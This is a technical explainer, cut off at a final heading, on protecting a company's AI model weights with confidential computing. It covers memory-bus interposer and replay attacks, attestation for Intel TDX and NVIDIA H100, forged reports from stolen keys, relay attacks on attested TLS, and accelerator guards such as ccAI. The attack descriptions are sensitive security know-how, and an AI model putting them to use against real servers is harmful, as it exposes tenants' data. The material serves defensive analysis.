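Intel's older version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted these attacks by using a mask that changed with every write. *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. According to Chuang and colleagues, the switch to deterministic encryption allowed protected memory to grow from 512 MB to 1 TB. The company's 140 GB of weights would take up more than 270 times the memory that the older design could protect.

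A stronger design adds a count of writes, or version number, to the encryption, as in the AI accelerators that Xuan and colleagues describe. In the toy example, writes 1 and 3 would produce different ciphertexts, so an observer couldn't build a dictionary. If write 2 went missing, the processor would check the old data against the new version number, and the data's authentication code wouldn't match.

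The version numbers are difficult to store securely. One terabyte of memory contains about 16 billion lines of 64 bytes. At 8 bytes each, their version numbers would take up 125 GB, or an eighth of the memory. Even compressed, they won't fit inside the processor. If they are kept in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old version number along with the old data.

Designers solve this by protecting the version numbers with more numbers, arranged in a tree whose top stays inside the processor. If each entry covers eight entries below it, a tree for 512 MB needs about 8 levels and a tree for 1 TB needs about 12. To read one line of data, the processor may first have to read and check several levels of the tree. It can keep recently used levels in its caches, but *SecDDR* (2022) still attributes the slowdown of secure memory to these extra accesses.

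Intel's cryptographic integrity mode avoids the extra traffic by storing its authentication code in space that the memory otherwise uses for error correction. That leaves less room to correct ordinary memory errors, so the server becomes less reliable. The code includes no version number, so an old line with its old code still passes the check. Intel's table of protections lists no defence against physical replay in either mode.

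Providers can't fix existing servers either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption engine. Programmers can protect individual secrets by storing them with fresh random data on each write, but this takes extra space and requires finding every place where a secret reaches memory. Intel says that adding random data only once helps little because it only makes the dictionary larger.

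The problem also affects processors from other makers. In *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, Peng, Li and Zhang analysed memory encryption in confidential VMs from Hygon, a Chinese manufacturer. They linked replay and ciphertext side-channel attacks on TEEs to flaws in the encryption's design.

Stronger protection may be easier to add to accelerators than to general-purpose processors. Xuan and colleagues point out that a neural network's memory accesses follow a pattern known before the calculation starts, so software can plan the security checks in advance. The weights don't change while a trained model runs, which also removes much of the work of updating authentication data. Intermediate results do change, and they account for much of the remaining overhead.

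### Memory inside the accelerator's package

De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues name two thorough defences against attacks on the memory bus. One is the stronger cryptography that they say Intel, AMD and Arm have "abandoned". The other is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, which they consider inflexible because it limits the memory's size. The H100 takes the second approach, and its 80 GB of HBM cannot be expanded.

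Designers who leave HBM unencrypted assume that an attacker can't practically tap it. HBM's physical differences from server memory support this assumption. A DIMM is easy to unplug, and an attacker can fit an interposer in its slot. HBM chips connect to the GPU through thousands of microscopic wires inside a sealed package, and an attacker would have to reach those wires while keeping the GPU working. None of the interposer attacks on DDR4 and DDR5 makes this easier. Volos et al. and Gu et al. both judged such an attack very difficult.

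Expert opinion about difficulty deserves some caution, because the estimated price of tapping server memory fell from about $170,000 to less than $1,000. But much of that fall came from discovering that old, cheap recorders could read the signals at a standard memory slot, which HBM doesn't have. The assumption that HBM is hard to tap therefore looks sound for a technician with ordinary tools, but much less certain for a state laboratory with specialised equipment and GPUs to practise on. If such a laboratory succeeded, it could read the weights without a dictionary of ciphertexts, because they would be in plaintext.

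Even that attacker would probably start with the server's DDR5 modules, because the same weights pass through them on their way to the GPU and DDRop costs $159.

The argument for leaving memory unencrypted also covers only memory inside the package, and many accelerators keep some or all of theirs outside it.

| Accelerator | Where it keeps its data |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, H200 and B200; Huawei Ascend 910A | HBM inside the package |
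| Graphcore IPU | Memory on the chip, for models small enough to fit |
| NVIDIA L4, L40, RTX A6000 and RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR chips on the circuit board |
| NVIDIA GH200 | HBM inside the GPU package, plus the Arm processor's memory outside it |
| Many FPGA cards | DDR memory on the card |

GDDR chips are soldered to the board, so they are harder to tap than a DIMM in a slot, but an attacker can reach their connections without opening the GPU package. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which NVIDIA supports in confidential mode, uses GDDR7. Before loading weights onto the card, the company should find out whether it encrypts this memory, because the argument for leaving HBM unencrypted depends on HBM being inside the GPU package.

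### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD accept that these attacks work but don't regard them as flaws in their products, because their threat models exclude physical attacks. Both companies leave the security of the building to the cloud provider. Intel says a 2021 publication already described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel did not plan to assign a CVE, a public vulnerability identifier, to WireTap or Battering RAM, and AMD did not plan to mitigate TEE.fail.

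That position is reasonable for some buyers. A hospital may trust a large cloud provider as an organisation and worry mainly about hackers who break into the hypervisor remotely. Memory encryption still helps against those hackers because they can't install an interposer. The chip makers also published the exclusion before the attacks appeared, so they did not add it in response to them.

The researchers answer that tenants buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, which has physical access to the machines. Schneier, a security writer, agrees that the attacks need physical access but adds that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His claim overstates what Intel and AMD promise, but it is closer to what many customers think they are buying.

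De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could get the access needed to install DDRop. A data-centre employee or contractor could do it, someone could plant the interposer before the server is delivered, or a government could compel the provider to cooperate. For Battering RAM, KU Leuven also mentions maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance, and says the attack leaves no trace.

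These routes differ in how likely they are to succeed, because TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the server's software as well as physical access. A lone insider needs both kinds of access or an accomplice, since a technician who replaces memory modules may have no administrator login and an administrator may never enter the building. An interposer planted in the supply chain is useless until someone also takes over the hypervisor. A government that can give orders to the provider can get both kinds of access, because the provider already has them.

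Chuang and colleagues found the exclusion hardest to defend in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. The operator may be an anonymous stranger who keeps the server at home, and the TEE is the network's only reason to trust that person. Some of these networks have since begun to check whether a machine is in a known data centre.

Chip makers sell protection against physical attack in other markets. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant Versal chips, which TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes as designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. AMD therefore seems to have chosen to leave such attacks out of SEV-SNP's threat model for the cloud market, although protecting a single embedded chip is a much smaller task than protecting a terabyte of removable memory.

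*TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix this year. In the meantime, providers could reduce the danger from insiders by ensuring that nobody who can open a server can also control its hypervisor. This would not protect tenants who mainly worry about the provider itself or the government it answers to.

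## What attestation proves about the machine

The company's key server sends the decryption key for the weights to any machine that passes its attestation checks, so the weights are only as safe as those checks. A server with a GPU needs two checks, one for the processor and its confidential VM and one for the GPU.

### The processor's report

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation by a security company, sets out the steps for Intel's TDX:

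1. During manufacture, Intel fuses two secret keys into each processor. It keeps a copy of one and no copy of the other.
2. The tenant sends the VM a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The VM passes the nonce to the processor, which returns a local report. This contains the nonce and measurements of Intel's TDX module, the VM's firmware and the software that started after it.
3. Only programs on the same server can verify the local report, so the VM gives it to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs outside the VM. The enclave derives an attestation key from the secret that Intel doesn't hold, and signs the report.
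4. A second Intel program signs the attestation key with the processor's certification key. Intel's certificate for that key leads back to Intel's root certificate.
5. The tenant verifies the signatures up to the root certificate and checks that Intel hasn't revoked any certificates. It then compares the nonce and the measurements with the values it expects.

The nonce prevents the host from replaying an old report. AMD's security coprocessor signs reports without a separate enclave, but the tenant's checks are similar.

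### The GPU's report

For the H100, NVIDIA issues the certificates. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its secret and its firmware measurements, and signs the new public key with its permanent identity key. Gu and colleagues traced the rest of the process by intercepting calls in the driver and in NVIDIA's attestation software:

1. Verification software in the VM collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and identity key, and the driver supplies the three above them.
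2. The software replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case an attacker has compromised the driver. It then verifies the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The GPU signs a report with 64 records, which contain hashes of its firmware and configuration.
4. The software reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct hashes for those versions, and compares them.
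5. If everything matches, the tenant can switch the GPU to its "ready" state. Until then, the GPU won't run workloads.

As CENSUS points out, the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself, and a malicious driver could tamper with the key exchange between the VM and the card. A tenant who checks only the GPU could therefore send their model weights to a genuine card through a malicious driver. The processor's attestation has to cover the driver, for example by verifying the VM's whole file system.

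### Releasing the key to the weights

CENSUS compares two ways to give a VM the key to its encrypted disk. In one, an outside key server like the company's supplies the key. In the other, the VM generates the key and seals it with a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of the security chip that records what a computer has booted. Only the same VM in the same state can recover the sealed key.

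Sealing the key in the VM works without a network connection, but nobody outside can revoke the key, even after an attack on the VM. A key server suits the company better because it can stop releasing keys as soon as researchers publish a new attack. But the model can't start if the key server is unreachable.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which adds no delay to users' requests. The evidence therefore shows the machine's state at start-up. Fabricked and DDRop both turned on debugging in a VM that could already have passed its checks. Repeating the checks every hour wouldn't reveal DDRop, because it leaves the VM's attestation status unchanged.

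### What CENSUS could verify on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried these checks in April 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines with TDX and H100s, and most of them worked. The team built its own Ubuntu image, calculated some of the expected measurements in advance, and matched one of the main boot measurements exactly. Google's verification tool also reproduced the VM's firmware measurement.

Google hadn't published that firmware's source code. CENSUS did rebuild Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the same hash as Intel's signed version. It found no way to do this for the TDX module, which is more important, because Intel offered no reproducible build.

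Intel's service for checking the processor and GPU together didn't work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS linked the two checks manually. The VM created a certificate and put its hash in the processor's report, along with the client's nonce. After verifying that report, the client opened an encrypted connection with the same certificate and asked the VM to attest its GPU. The client uploaded its workload only after NVIDIA's attestation service had confirmed the result.

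Intel's service returns a signed verdict on the attestation report. CENSUS warns tenants to compare the verdict with the original report, because otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware. During testing, CENSUS found a bug that showed how an unintentional error could undermine the result.

False alarms are another practical problem. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation may fail because of a mismatch in record 9, and that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. The workaround involves fully stopping the VM. A tenant whose service is down may be tempted to ignore record 9 instead, and could then miss a real change in what that record measures.

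### Five premises behind the decision

Suppose both reports pass. The company still relies on five premises when it releases the key:

1. The processor's report is genuine.
2. The GPU's report is genuine.
3. Both reports come from the same machine.
4. That machine is somewhere a physical attack is unlikely.
5. The company's connection ends inside that machine's confidential VM.

The signatures are direct evidence only that the reports are genuine, and even a valid signature can be misleading. The company needs other evidence for the remaining premises.

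### Forged processor reports

A signature on an attestation report shows only that the signer had the signing key. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues stole an Intel certification key, which let them certify their own attestation keys and forge reports. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust level. Anyone who compared the measurements with their own list of correct values would reject that report, but a forger could copy the correct values.

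The stolen key can come from any processor that the company would accept. An attacker can therefore avoid the guards at the company's provider by buying a server, probing it at home and using its key to impersonate a machine in a data centre.

Shen and Qin used software alone, with no probe, to extract the secret behind AMD Milan's attestation reports. CENSUS notes that Intel can derive each processor's certification key and could re-sign an altered report without breaking the certificate chain, though it describes this as unlikely. A genuine key can also sign a report with false contents, as happened when DDRop gave a VM the wrong launch measurement.

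### A genuine GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running applications in TDX VMs, with a Jupyter notebook host and a chat interface for a language model. They combined a forged processor report with a real report from a GPU in a different computer. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

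The attack worked because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular VM (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). The attacker didn't need to own a GPU. A user of the chat interface could have checked both reports, found nothing wrong, and typed private questions into an unprotected machine.

NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls and the checks in technologies such as TDX reduce the risk. That is reasonable as long as the processor's report is genuine, because an untampered driver in a genuine VM agrees on keys with the card it has checked and sends data only under those keys. But only this software links the processor's report to the card's. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, which is the evidence about the software, nothing ensures that the two reports belong together.

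### What would tie the GPU to the VM

The simplest approach is to embed the GPU's report in the processor's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts NVIDIA's report in a field of the TDX report that the VM can set, so the processor's signature covers both. This shows that the VM had the GPU's report, but not that the GPU was in the same server. A forger with a stolen processor key could embed a report from a GPU in another server.

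A nonce doesn't solve the problem either. The company could ask the GPU to sign a nonce derived from the VM's public key, but a GPU signs any nonce it receives, so an attacker could forward the request to a GPU elsewhere.

A stronger link requires each chip's report to identify the other chip. Under TDISP, the processor's security manager authenticates the GPU directly, so the processor's report could include the GPU's identity. If the GPU also signed the identity of the processor in its session, a borrowed GPU report would contain the wrong processor's identity.

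No vendor appears to have added such a link since TEE.fail. Intel describes a combined check that collects independent evidence for the VM and the GPU, then forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. NVIDIA says its own service verifies the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. Checking both reports at once doesn't prove that they came from the same machine. The device attestation phase of TDISP may eventually provide that proof, but Linux support for it is unfinished.

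Even a perfect link would not have protected the company's weights from an attacker with a forged processor report. The key server would have sent the decryption key to the attacker's machine, which could have copied the weights before any GPU was involved. Protecting the processor's keys is more urgent, because the link would mainly stop an attacker from claiming a GPU they don't have.

### Why the report doesn't reveal the location

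A processor's attestation report identifies its model, its microcode version and the software it launched. Intel fuses the secrets the report's signature depends on into the processor before shipping it, and the processor doesn't detect where it is installed. Chip makers rely on the provider to guard the building, but the report contains no information about the building. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin, "I don't even have a way to verify where the server is."

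The Ritual employee gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs use. Anyone with a TDX server could run that firmware in a basement and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre, because Google doesn't sign anything that ties the processor to its buildings. In the first half of 2026, Google was reportedly working on a fix.

Microsoft Azure provides a signed statement that a VM runs in Azure. The tradeoff is that the hardware report measures a layer of Microsoft's software rather than the tenant's operating system, and tenants can't confirm that this layer matches Microsoft's published source code.

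The problem applies to GPU reports too. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying an individual GPU by its memory timing, together with a check of its network location. The method needs no vendor key, but it is intended for consumer cards without a confidential mode.

### Proof of cloud and approved processors

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap* uses "proof of cloud" to mean cryptographic evidence that a workload runs on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure, and compares two designs.

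Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) relies on the provider's inventory. When the provider installs a server, the server generates an identifier, and the provider signs a statement that this identifier belongs to one of its machines. The processor includes the identifier in its attestation reports, so a tenant can check it against the signed statement. If someone steals the server's keys, the provider can reset the identifier, which invalidates the old endorsement.

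*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from the server's TPM to the VM's attestation report. An attacker might run the VM at home and fetch TPM evidence from a real cloud server. DCEA counters this by requiring some of the same measurements to appear in both sets of evidence and by putting a hash of the TPM's key in the VM's report. Time limits help expose answers sent from far away. If a tenant rents a server without the provider's hypervisor, DCEA can also check the hypervisor someone else installed.

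Some blockchain networks use people instead. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends witnesses to verify that a provider controls a particular machine. Other networks keep lists of approved processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend these lists as stricter than a general location check.

| Scheme | Whom the tenant trusts about the location | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| POE | The provider's inventory staff | Specification published; tools incomplete in the first half of the year |
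| DCEA | The provider, which certifies the TPM | Research design |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses | In use, but each processor needs its own visit |
| List of approved processors | Whoever maintains the list | In use on some blockchain networks |

POE may have advanced since then, because *TEE Anchor*, from September, cites a public Intel code repository for it. The Ritual employee knew of no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

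All four schemes make a stolen key less useful. A key from a server that nobody had endorsed would fail. But a thief who obtained the key of an endorsed server could forge reports with the right identifier until the provider noticed and reset it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that a dishonest operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building, and its evidence would remain valid until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records.

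The schemes also require tenants to put back some of the trust in the cloud provider that confidential computing was meant to reduce. In Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's threat model, the provider has to guard the hardware and keep honest records, but its hypervisor can still be hostile. This suits a company worried about remote hackers or an impostor's server. It doesn't help a company that fears the provider itself or a government that can give the provider orders, because those attackers would work inside the endorsed building. Renting from several providers would make this worse, since each one that held the weights could leak them.

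The Ritual employee quotes a more modest view of the technology from Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary, and that confidential computing should instead make it too expensive to compel a provider to disclose customers' data. On that view, relying on the provider's building is acceptable, and endorsements help confirm that the tenant has reached the right one.

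### Where the tenant's connection ends

Attestation evidence can be correct and still describe a different machine from the one the user is connected to. Ordinary TLS verifies that a server holds the certificate for a domain name. Attested TLS adds this evidence, so the user also learns what hardware and software the server uses.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found a weakness in protocols that send this evidence in place of the ordinary certificate (*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, 2026). The user learns that some genuine TEE is running the right program, but not whose TEE it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to another server that produces acceptable evidence. If the company publishes its program for auditing, for example, an attacker could run a copy on a real TDX server with a memory probe attached. The abstract of a talk on the paper lists Intel's RA-TLS and a draft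 internet standard as the affected protocols.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay attack that still works after a designer has fixed diversion. The attacker answers the user's connection and passes the request for evidence to the company's real VM. The VM returns valid evidence, which the attacker forwards. The user accepts it and encrypts the prompt to the attacker. To exploit CVE-2026-33697, the attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the VM uses for TLS.

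Designers try to prevent relays by including something from the connection in the evidence. Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways to do this during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys:

| What the evidence includes | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | – |
| The client's attestation nonce | – |
| An early exporter, a value derived at the start of the handshake | – |
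| The server's public key | – |
| The attestation nonce and the early exporter | – |
| The attestation nonce and the public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's AI service, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
| The attestation nonce, the early exporter and the public key | An earlier version of the draft standard |

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven was secure. An attacker relaying messages between the user and the VM can pass on a nonce or a public key because neither is secret. After the handshake, however, the two ends of a connection share secret keys. The attacker's connection to the user has different keys from its connection to the VM, so evidence tied to the VM connection's keys wouldn't match the user's. They therefore recommend sending the evidence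 after the handshake.

CVE-2026-33697 is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and the affected projects have responded differently. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the flaw, and *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, announces a new Cocos design that ties the evidence to the TLS session. Cocos AI published two more advisories in August 2026, both rated 9.1, including one for accepting evidence when the field that should link it to the session was empty. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its implementation in July, and the draft standard's authors withdrew the draft a day later. In September, the software company Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems published an advisory, but Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable that month.

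SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's affected service as Private Processing for WhatsApp. Meta told Goodin in 2025 that its WhatsApp system had extra protection against impersonation by TEE.fail attackers, but it said this before the CVE, and the statement doesn't settle whether a relay would work.

Sardar and colleagues argue that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because this flaw's score is higher than Fabricked's 5.9. The scores are a poor basis for that comparison because TEE.fail, which undermines every check that relies on a stolen key's signature, has no score. The chip makers consider it out of scope. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written by a vendor, makes the fairer point that the researchers broke a way of building the protocol, not the hardware or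 attestation itself. Software developers can fix this flaw without waiting for new chips.

The company can protect its users by keeping its ordinary certificate, which a diverted server wouldn't have, and by sending evidence tied to the connection's keys after the handshake. The company's exchange with the key server is already harder to relay because only the attested VM can decrypt the key server's reply. An attacker who forwards the messages would still have to steal the VM's private key.

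## Protecting accelerators that have no confidential mode, and how the designs compare

GPU-CC and its newer versions protect only recent NVIDIA GPUs. Clouds also rent older GPUs and accelerators from other makers. Wang and colleagues, who designed ccAI, report that most providers still rely on cards with no built-in protection. If the company from the earlier example rents one of these cards, its weights lose the confidential VM's protection as soon as they leave the processor.

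### What each maker offers in late 2026

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have the most developed support for confidential computing, but the choice in a given cloud can be narrow. Google Cloud's confidential accelerator products all use these two generations (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists only two machine types with confidential GPUs, one with a single H100 and one with a single RTX PRO 6000, and Google doesn't let tenants join these machines into clusters. The company's 140 GB of weights would fit on neither. At 1 byte per parameter instead of 2, they would just fit on the H100, with little room left for the key-value cache.

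The RTX PRO 6000 machine became generally available on 7 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's release notes. It uses AMD's SEV, while Google Cloud lists SEV-SNP only for a different machine type. SEV encrypts a VM's memory but lacks the page-ownership table that SEV-SNP added, so a hostile hypervisor has more ways to interfere with the VM that controls the GPU.

AMD's newest GPUs have some of the features that confidential computing needs. AMD (2026) launched the Instinct MI400 series in July with secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and unspecified "hardware-based protections". The announcement doesn't mention attestation or confidential VMs. The GPUs may support both, but a tenant would need AMD's technical documentation to confirm it.

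Google doesn't let tenants attach its TPUs to confidential VMs. It uses TPUs for a private service of its own, but a company can't rent the same protection to run its own private model. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties that Google considers comparable to a TEE. Nobody can open a command line on these machines, and each server checks the others' attestation evidence before sending them data. But Google's own systems perform these checks. An outside auditor reviewed the design, and Google planned to let experts inspect the evidence later.

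Amazon's cloud division, AWS, asks tenants to trust its software. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) says that AWS built its servers so that no employee can log in to them or read a customer's memory, and that this protection extends to AI accelerators. AWS backs the claim with contract terms and a 330,000-line machine-checked proof that its newest isolation software keeps VMs apart. A single Trainium3, the AWS chip that became available in December 2025, could barely hold the company's weights, since it has 144 GB of memory according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

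That is much stronger than an ordinary promise, but AWS's hypervisor stays in the tenant's TCB. The proof covers isolation between VMs and doesn't show that data reaches a Trainium chip encrypted. Amazon once announced plans to extend its encrypted path for sensitive data beyond the processor, but Wilson's list of security milestones up to 2026 doesn't include that extension.

The published evidence on protecting Chinese accelerators comes from research. A team from Huawei and ETH Zurich built a confidential mode for Huawei's Ascend 910A, and Wang and colleagues tested ccAI on Enflame's S60 GPU. Neither project shows that a tenant can rent these chips with protection.

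| Accelerator | Protection described for tenants | Evidence about the accelerator itself |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Confidential mode with a confidential VM | Signed report from the GPU |
| AMD Instinct MI400 | Secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs | None described at launch |
| Google TPU | None with confidential VMs | Google checks it internally |
| AWS Trainium | No access for AWS staff | None described; tenants can attest the VM's software |
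| Huawei Ascend 910A | Research prototype | Signed firmware version, in the prototype |
| Enflame S60 | Research prototype with ccAI | Depends on ccAI's controller |

### How ccAI guards an ordinary accelerator

NVIDIA built its defences into the GPU. Wang and colleagues put theirs on a separate circuit, the PCIe security controller, which sits between the server's PCIe slot and the accelerator. Accelerators differ in their memory, commands and drivers, but those that use PCIe all send and receive packets in the same format. A controller that can parse these packets can therefore protect many kinds of accelerator.

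The controller works with the Adaptor, a program in the confidential VM. The Adaptor encrypts outgoing data and decrypts the results, so the tenant can keep its existing AI software and the accelerator maker's driver. The VM and the controller agree on keys before work begins. A security module on the controller measures the controller's firmware and signs the measurement, so the tenant can check the controller as well as the VM.

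Every packet to or from the accelerator passes through a filter with two stages. The first stage compares the packet's type and sender with a list of rules. A final rule discards anything that the others don't allow. The second stage also looks at the receiver and the memory address, then chooses how to treat the packet:

| Treatment | Typical packets | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Requests from other VMs or devices | Discards them |
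| Write-read protected | Weights, prompts, results | Encrypts or decrypts them and checks for changes |
| Write protected | Commands, register settings, non-secret code | Leaves them readable but checks for changes and unsafe values |
| Fully accessible | Interrupts, status requests | Passes them on unchanged |

Encrypting only what is secret saves time, but the tenant's security then depends on the rules being correct. If a rule put the address of a prompt in the wrong category, the prompt could cross the link in plaintext. The tenant can change the rules through the Adaptor, which encrypts them before sending them to the controller so that the host can't substitute its own.

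### Three packets on their way to the card

Suppose the company runs a smaller model on an NVIDIA A100, which has no confidential mode. The A100 needs a block of weights from the VM:

1. The driver tells the GPU to fetch the block by DMA, just as it would without ccAI.
2. The controller notes the address and size of the GPU's request and passes them to the Adaptor.
3. The Adaptor encrypts the block and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer.
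4. The ciphertext crosses PCIe. The filter recognises the VM as the sender and the address as one that holds model data, so it selects write-read protection.
5. The controller finds the matching authentication tag, which travels in a separate packet. It checks the tag, decrypts the weights, puts the original header back on and sends the packet to the GPU.

The GPU receives ordinary plaintext and doesn't need to know that the controller exists.

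Next, the driver sends a command that sets the register holding the address of the GPU's page tables. The value isn't secret, so the filter selects write protection. Someone with a probe can read the command but shouldn't be able to alter it, because the controller checks its signature. The controller also checks that the new value is correct, since a wrong one could point the GPU at an attacker's tables. Wang and colleagues say little about how a signature is attached when an unmodified driver writes directly to a register, so this path is harder to assess than the data path.

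If a malicious network card in the same server tries to read the GPU's memory, the filter's first stage finds no rule that allows this sender and discards the request. The card could get past that stage by copying the VM's requester ID. If it then tried to write false weights, the integrity check would fail because the card doesn't have the key. A forged read is harder to block because a read request has no contents to authenticate. Secrecy then depends on the controller encrypting the GPU's reply, which its rules should require for any address that holds secret data.

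When a job ends, the controller resets the accelerator to clear its memory, caches and registers before anyone else can use it.

### What the ccAI tests measured

Wang and colleagues built the controller on an Intel FPGA and connected it to five accelerators: three NVIDIA GPUs (an A100, a T4 and an RTX 4090-series card), the Enflame S60, and an NPU from the AI chip maker Tenstorrent. The same design worked with all five and their existing drivers. On a fixed test with one request at a time, the slowdown ranged from 0.34 to 2.40 percent.

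The paper's headline range of 0.05 to 5.67 percent is the increase in total response time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the A100. With short prompts, the increase was about 0.5 percent for one request, 1.5 percent for a batch of 12 and just over 5 percent for batches of 24 or more. The headline range does not cover the delay before the first token, which grew by as much as 6.13 percent.

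They also ran nine models of 1.3 to 83 billion parameters, with overheads below 5 percent. They compressed the larger models heavily to fit each on a single card, down to 2 bits per parameter for the largest. The tests therefore don't cover a model like the company's, which needs several cards at 2 bytes per parameter. The prototype has one controller for each accelerator and does not protect direct links between accelerators, such as NVLink.

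Most of the speed comes from software optimizations. An early version sent many small messages between the Adaptor and the controller. Grouping these messages and using the processor's encryption instructions cut the response time by 87 to 90 percent.

Slower PCIe connections raised ccAI's overhead from 0.68 percent to about 4.5 percent. When the researchers limited the GPU's memory, which forced the cache to keep moving to and from the server's memory, ccAI added less than 2 percent. These tests are useful because they increase the work that ccAI slows down. The results exclude the time to load a model, when most of the encrypted data crosses the link.

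### A sealed box around the plaintext

The controller decrypts the weights before they reach the accelerator, so the short PCIe connection between the two carries plaintext. Someone who attached an analyser there could record the weights, as the Hermes attack did on an unprotected GPU. On cards such as the T4, whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package, an attacker could also try to tap the memory.

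Wang and colleagues propose sealing the controller, the accelerator and the connection in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. The security module would read the sensors regularly and include their state in its attestation evidence. A tenant who asked for new evidence could then see that somebody had opened the chassis.

This design would detect an intrusion but not necessarily prevent a theft. An attacker might copy weights between two sensor readings, or after a reading but before the tenant's next request for evidence. The design would be stronger if the controller erased its keys and stopped the accelerator as soon as a sensor reading changed, but Wang and colleagues don't describe such a response. Someone could also fit a probe before the box was sealed, so the tenant has to trust whoever assembled it. Data-centre staff would need a way to replace a faulty card and reseal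 the box without giving an attacker the same opportunity.

The published prototype connects the FPGA and the accelerator through a standard PCIe slot. Wang and colleagues analyze the design's security by reasoning and report no attack experiments, such as attempts to open a sealed chassis or defeat its sensors.

| Claim about ccAI | Basis |
|---|---|
| Works with five accelerators and their existing drivers | Tested |
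| Slows one accelerator by a few percent at most in typical use | Tested |
| Blocks forged requests and detects replayed or missing packets | Argued from the design |
| Reveals physical tampering through the chassis | Argued from the design |
| Can verify a card that has no identity key | Proposed, using an existing software method |
| Can support several accelerators or tenants per controller | Proposed |

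The fifth claim matters especially for old hardware. If a card can't sign a challenge, the controller can't directly distinguish it from a modified card. Software attestation makes the card run a test calculation and checks the answer and, usually, how long it took, but this is weaker evidence than a signature from a key locked inside the chip. The controller also monitors only PCIe, so if the server's management controller can reach the card over separate wires, the provider would have to disconnect or guard those too.

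### Moving the whole job to an isolated platform

HETEE, a 2020 design, also places its protection outside ordinary accelerators, but covers a whole rack of servers. Its security controller assigns accelerators to isolated computing nodes over a shared PCIe network. The software that drives the accelerators runs on small separate servers instead of the tenant's usual machine, so a flaw in that machine's processor wouldn't directly expose the work.

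Wang and colleagues object that some servers lack the PCIe features HETEE needs, and that tenants have to change their programs to use its special commands. Their criticism is reasonable for a provider that wants to protect servers it already owns. A provider building a new rack might prefer HETEE, since one security controller can manage many accelerators.

### Extending the processor's protection

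ACAI, Sridhara and colleagues' design for Arm processors, lets an accelerator share a protected region of memory with the one confidential VM that owns it. Both use the same address translations, so the host can't map the same address to one page for the accelerator and another for the VM.

ACAI doesn't protect old accelerators, because it relies on PCIe encryption and a TEE inside the card. Its designers estimate that other work on the server slows by 3.8 percent when a GPU is in use and by 1.9 percent when an FPGA is.

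CAGE uses the same Arm architecture for GPUs on the same chip as the processor. In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues call this a more straightforward setting because the data doesn't cross PCIe and the GPU has no separate memory. CAGE might suit a phone or a small server, but it wouldn't protect the add-on cards in the company's server.

### Changing the accelerator itself

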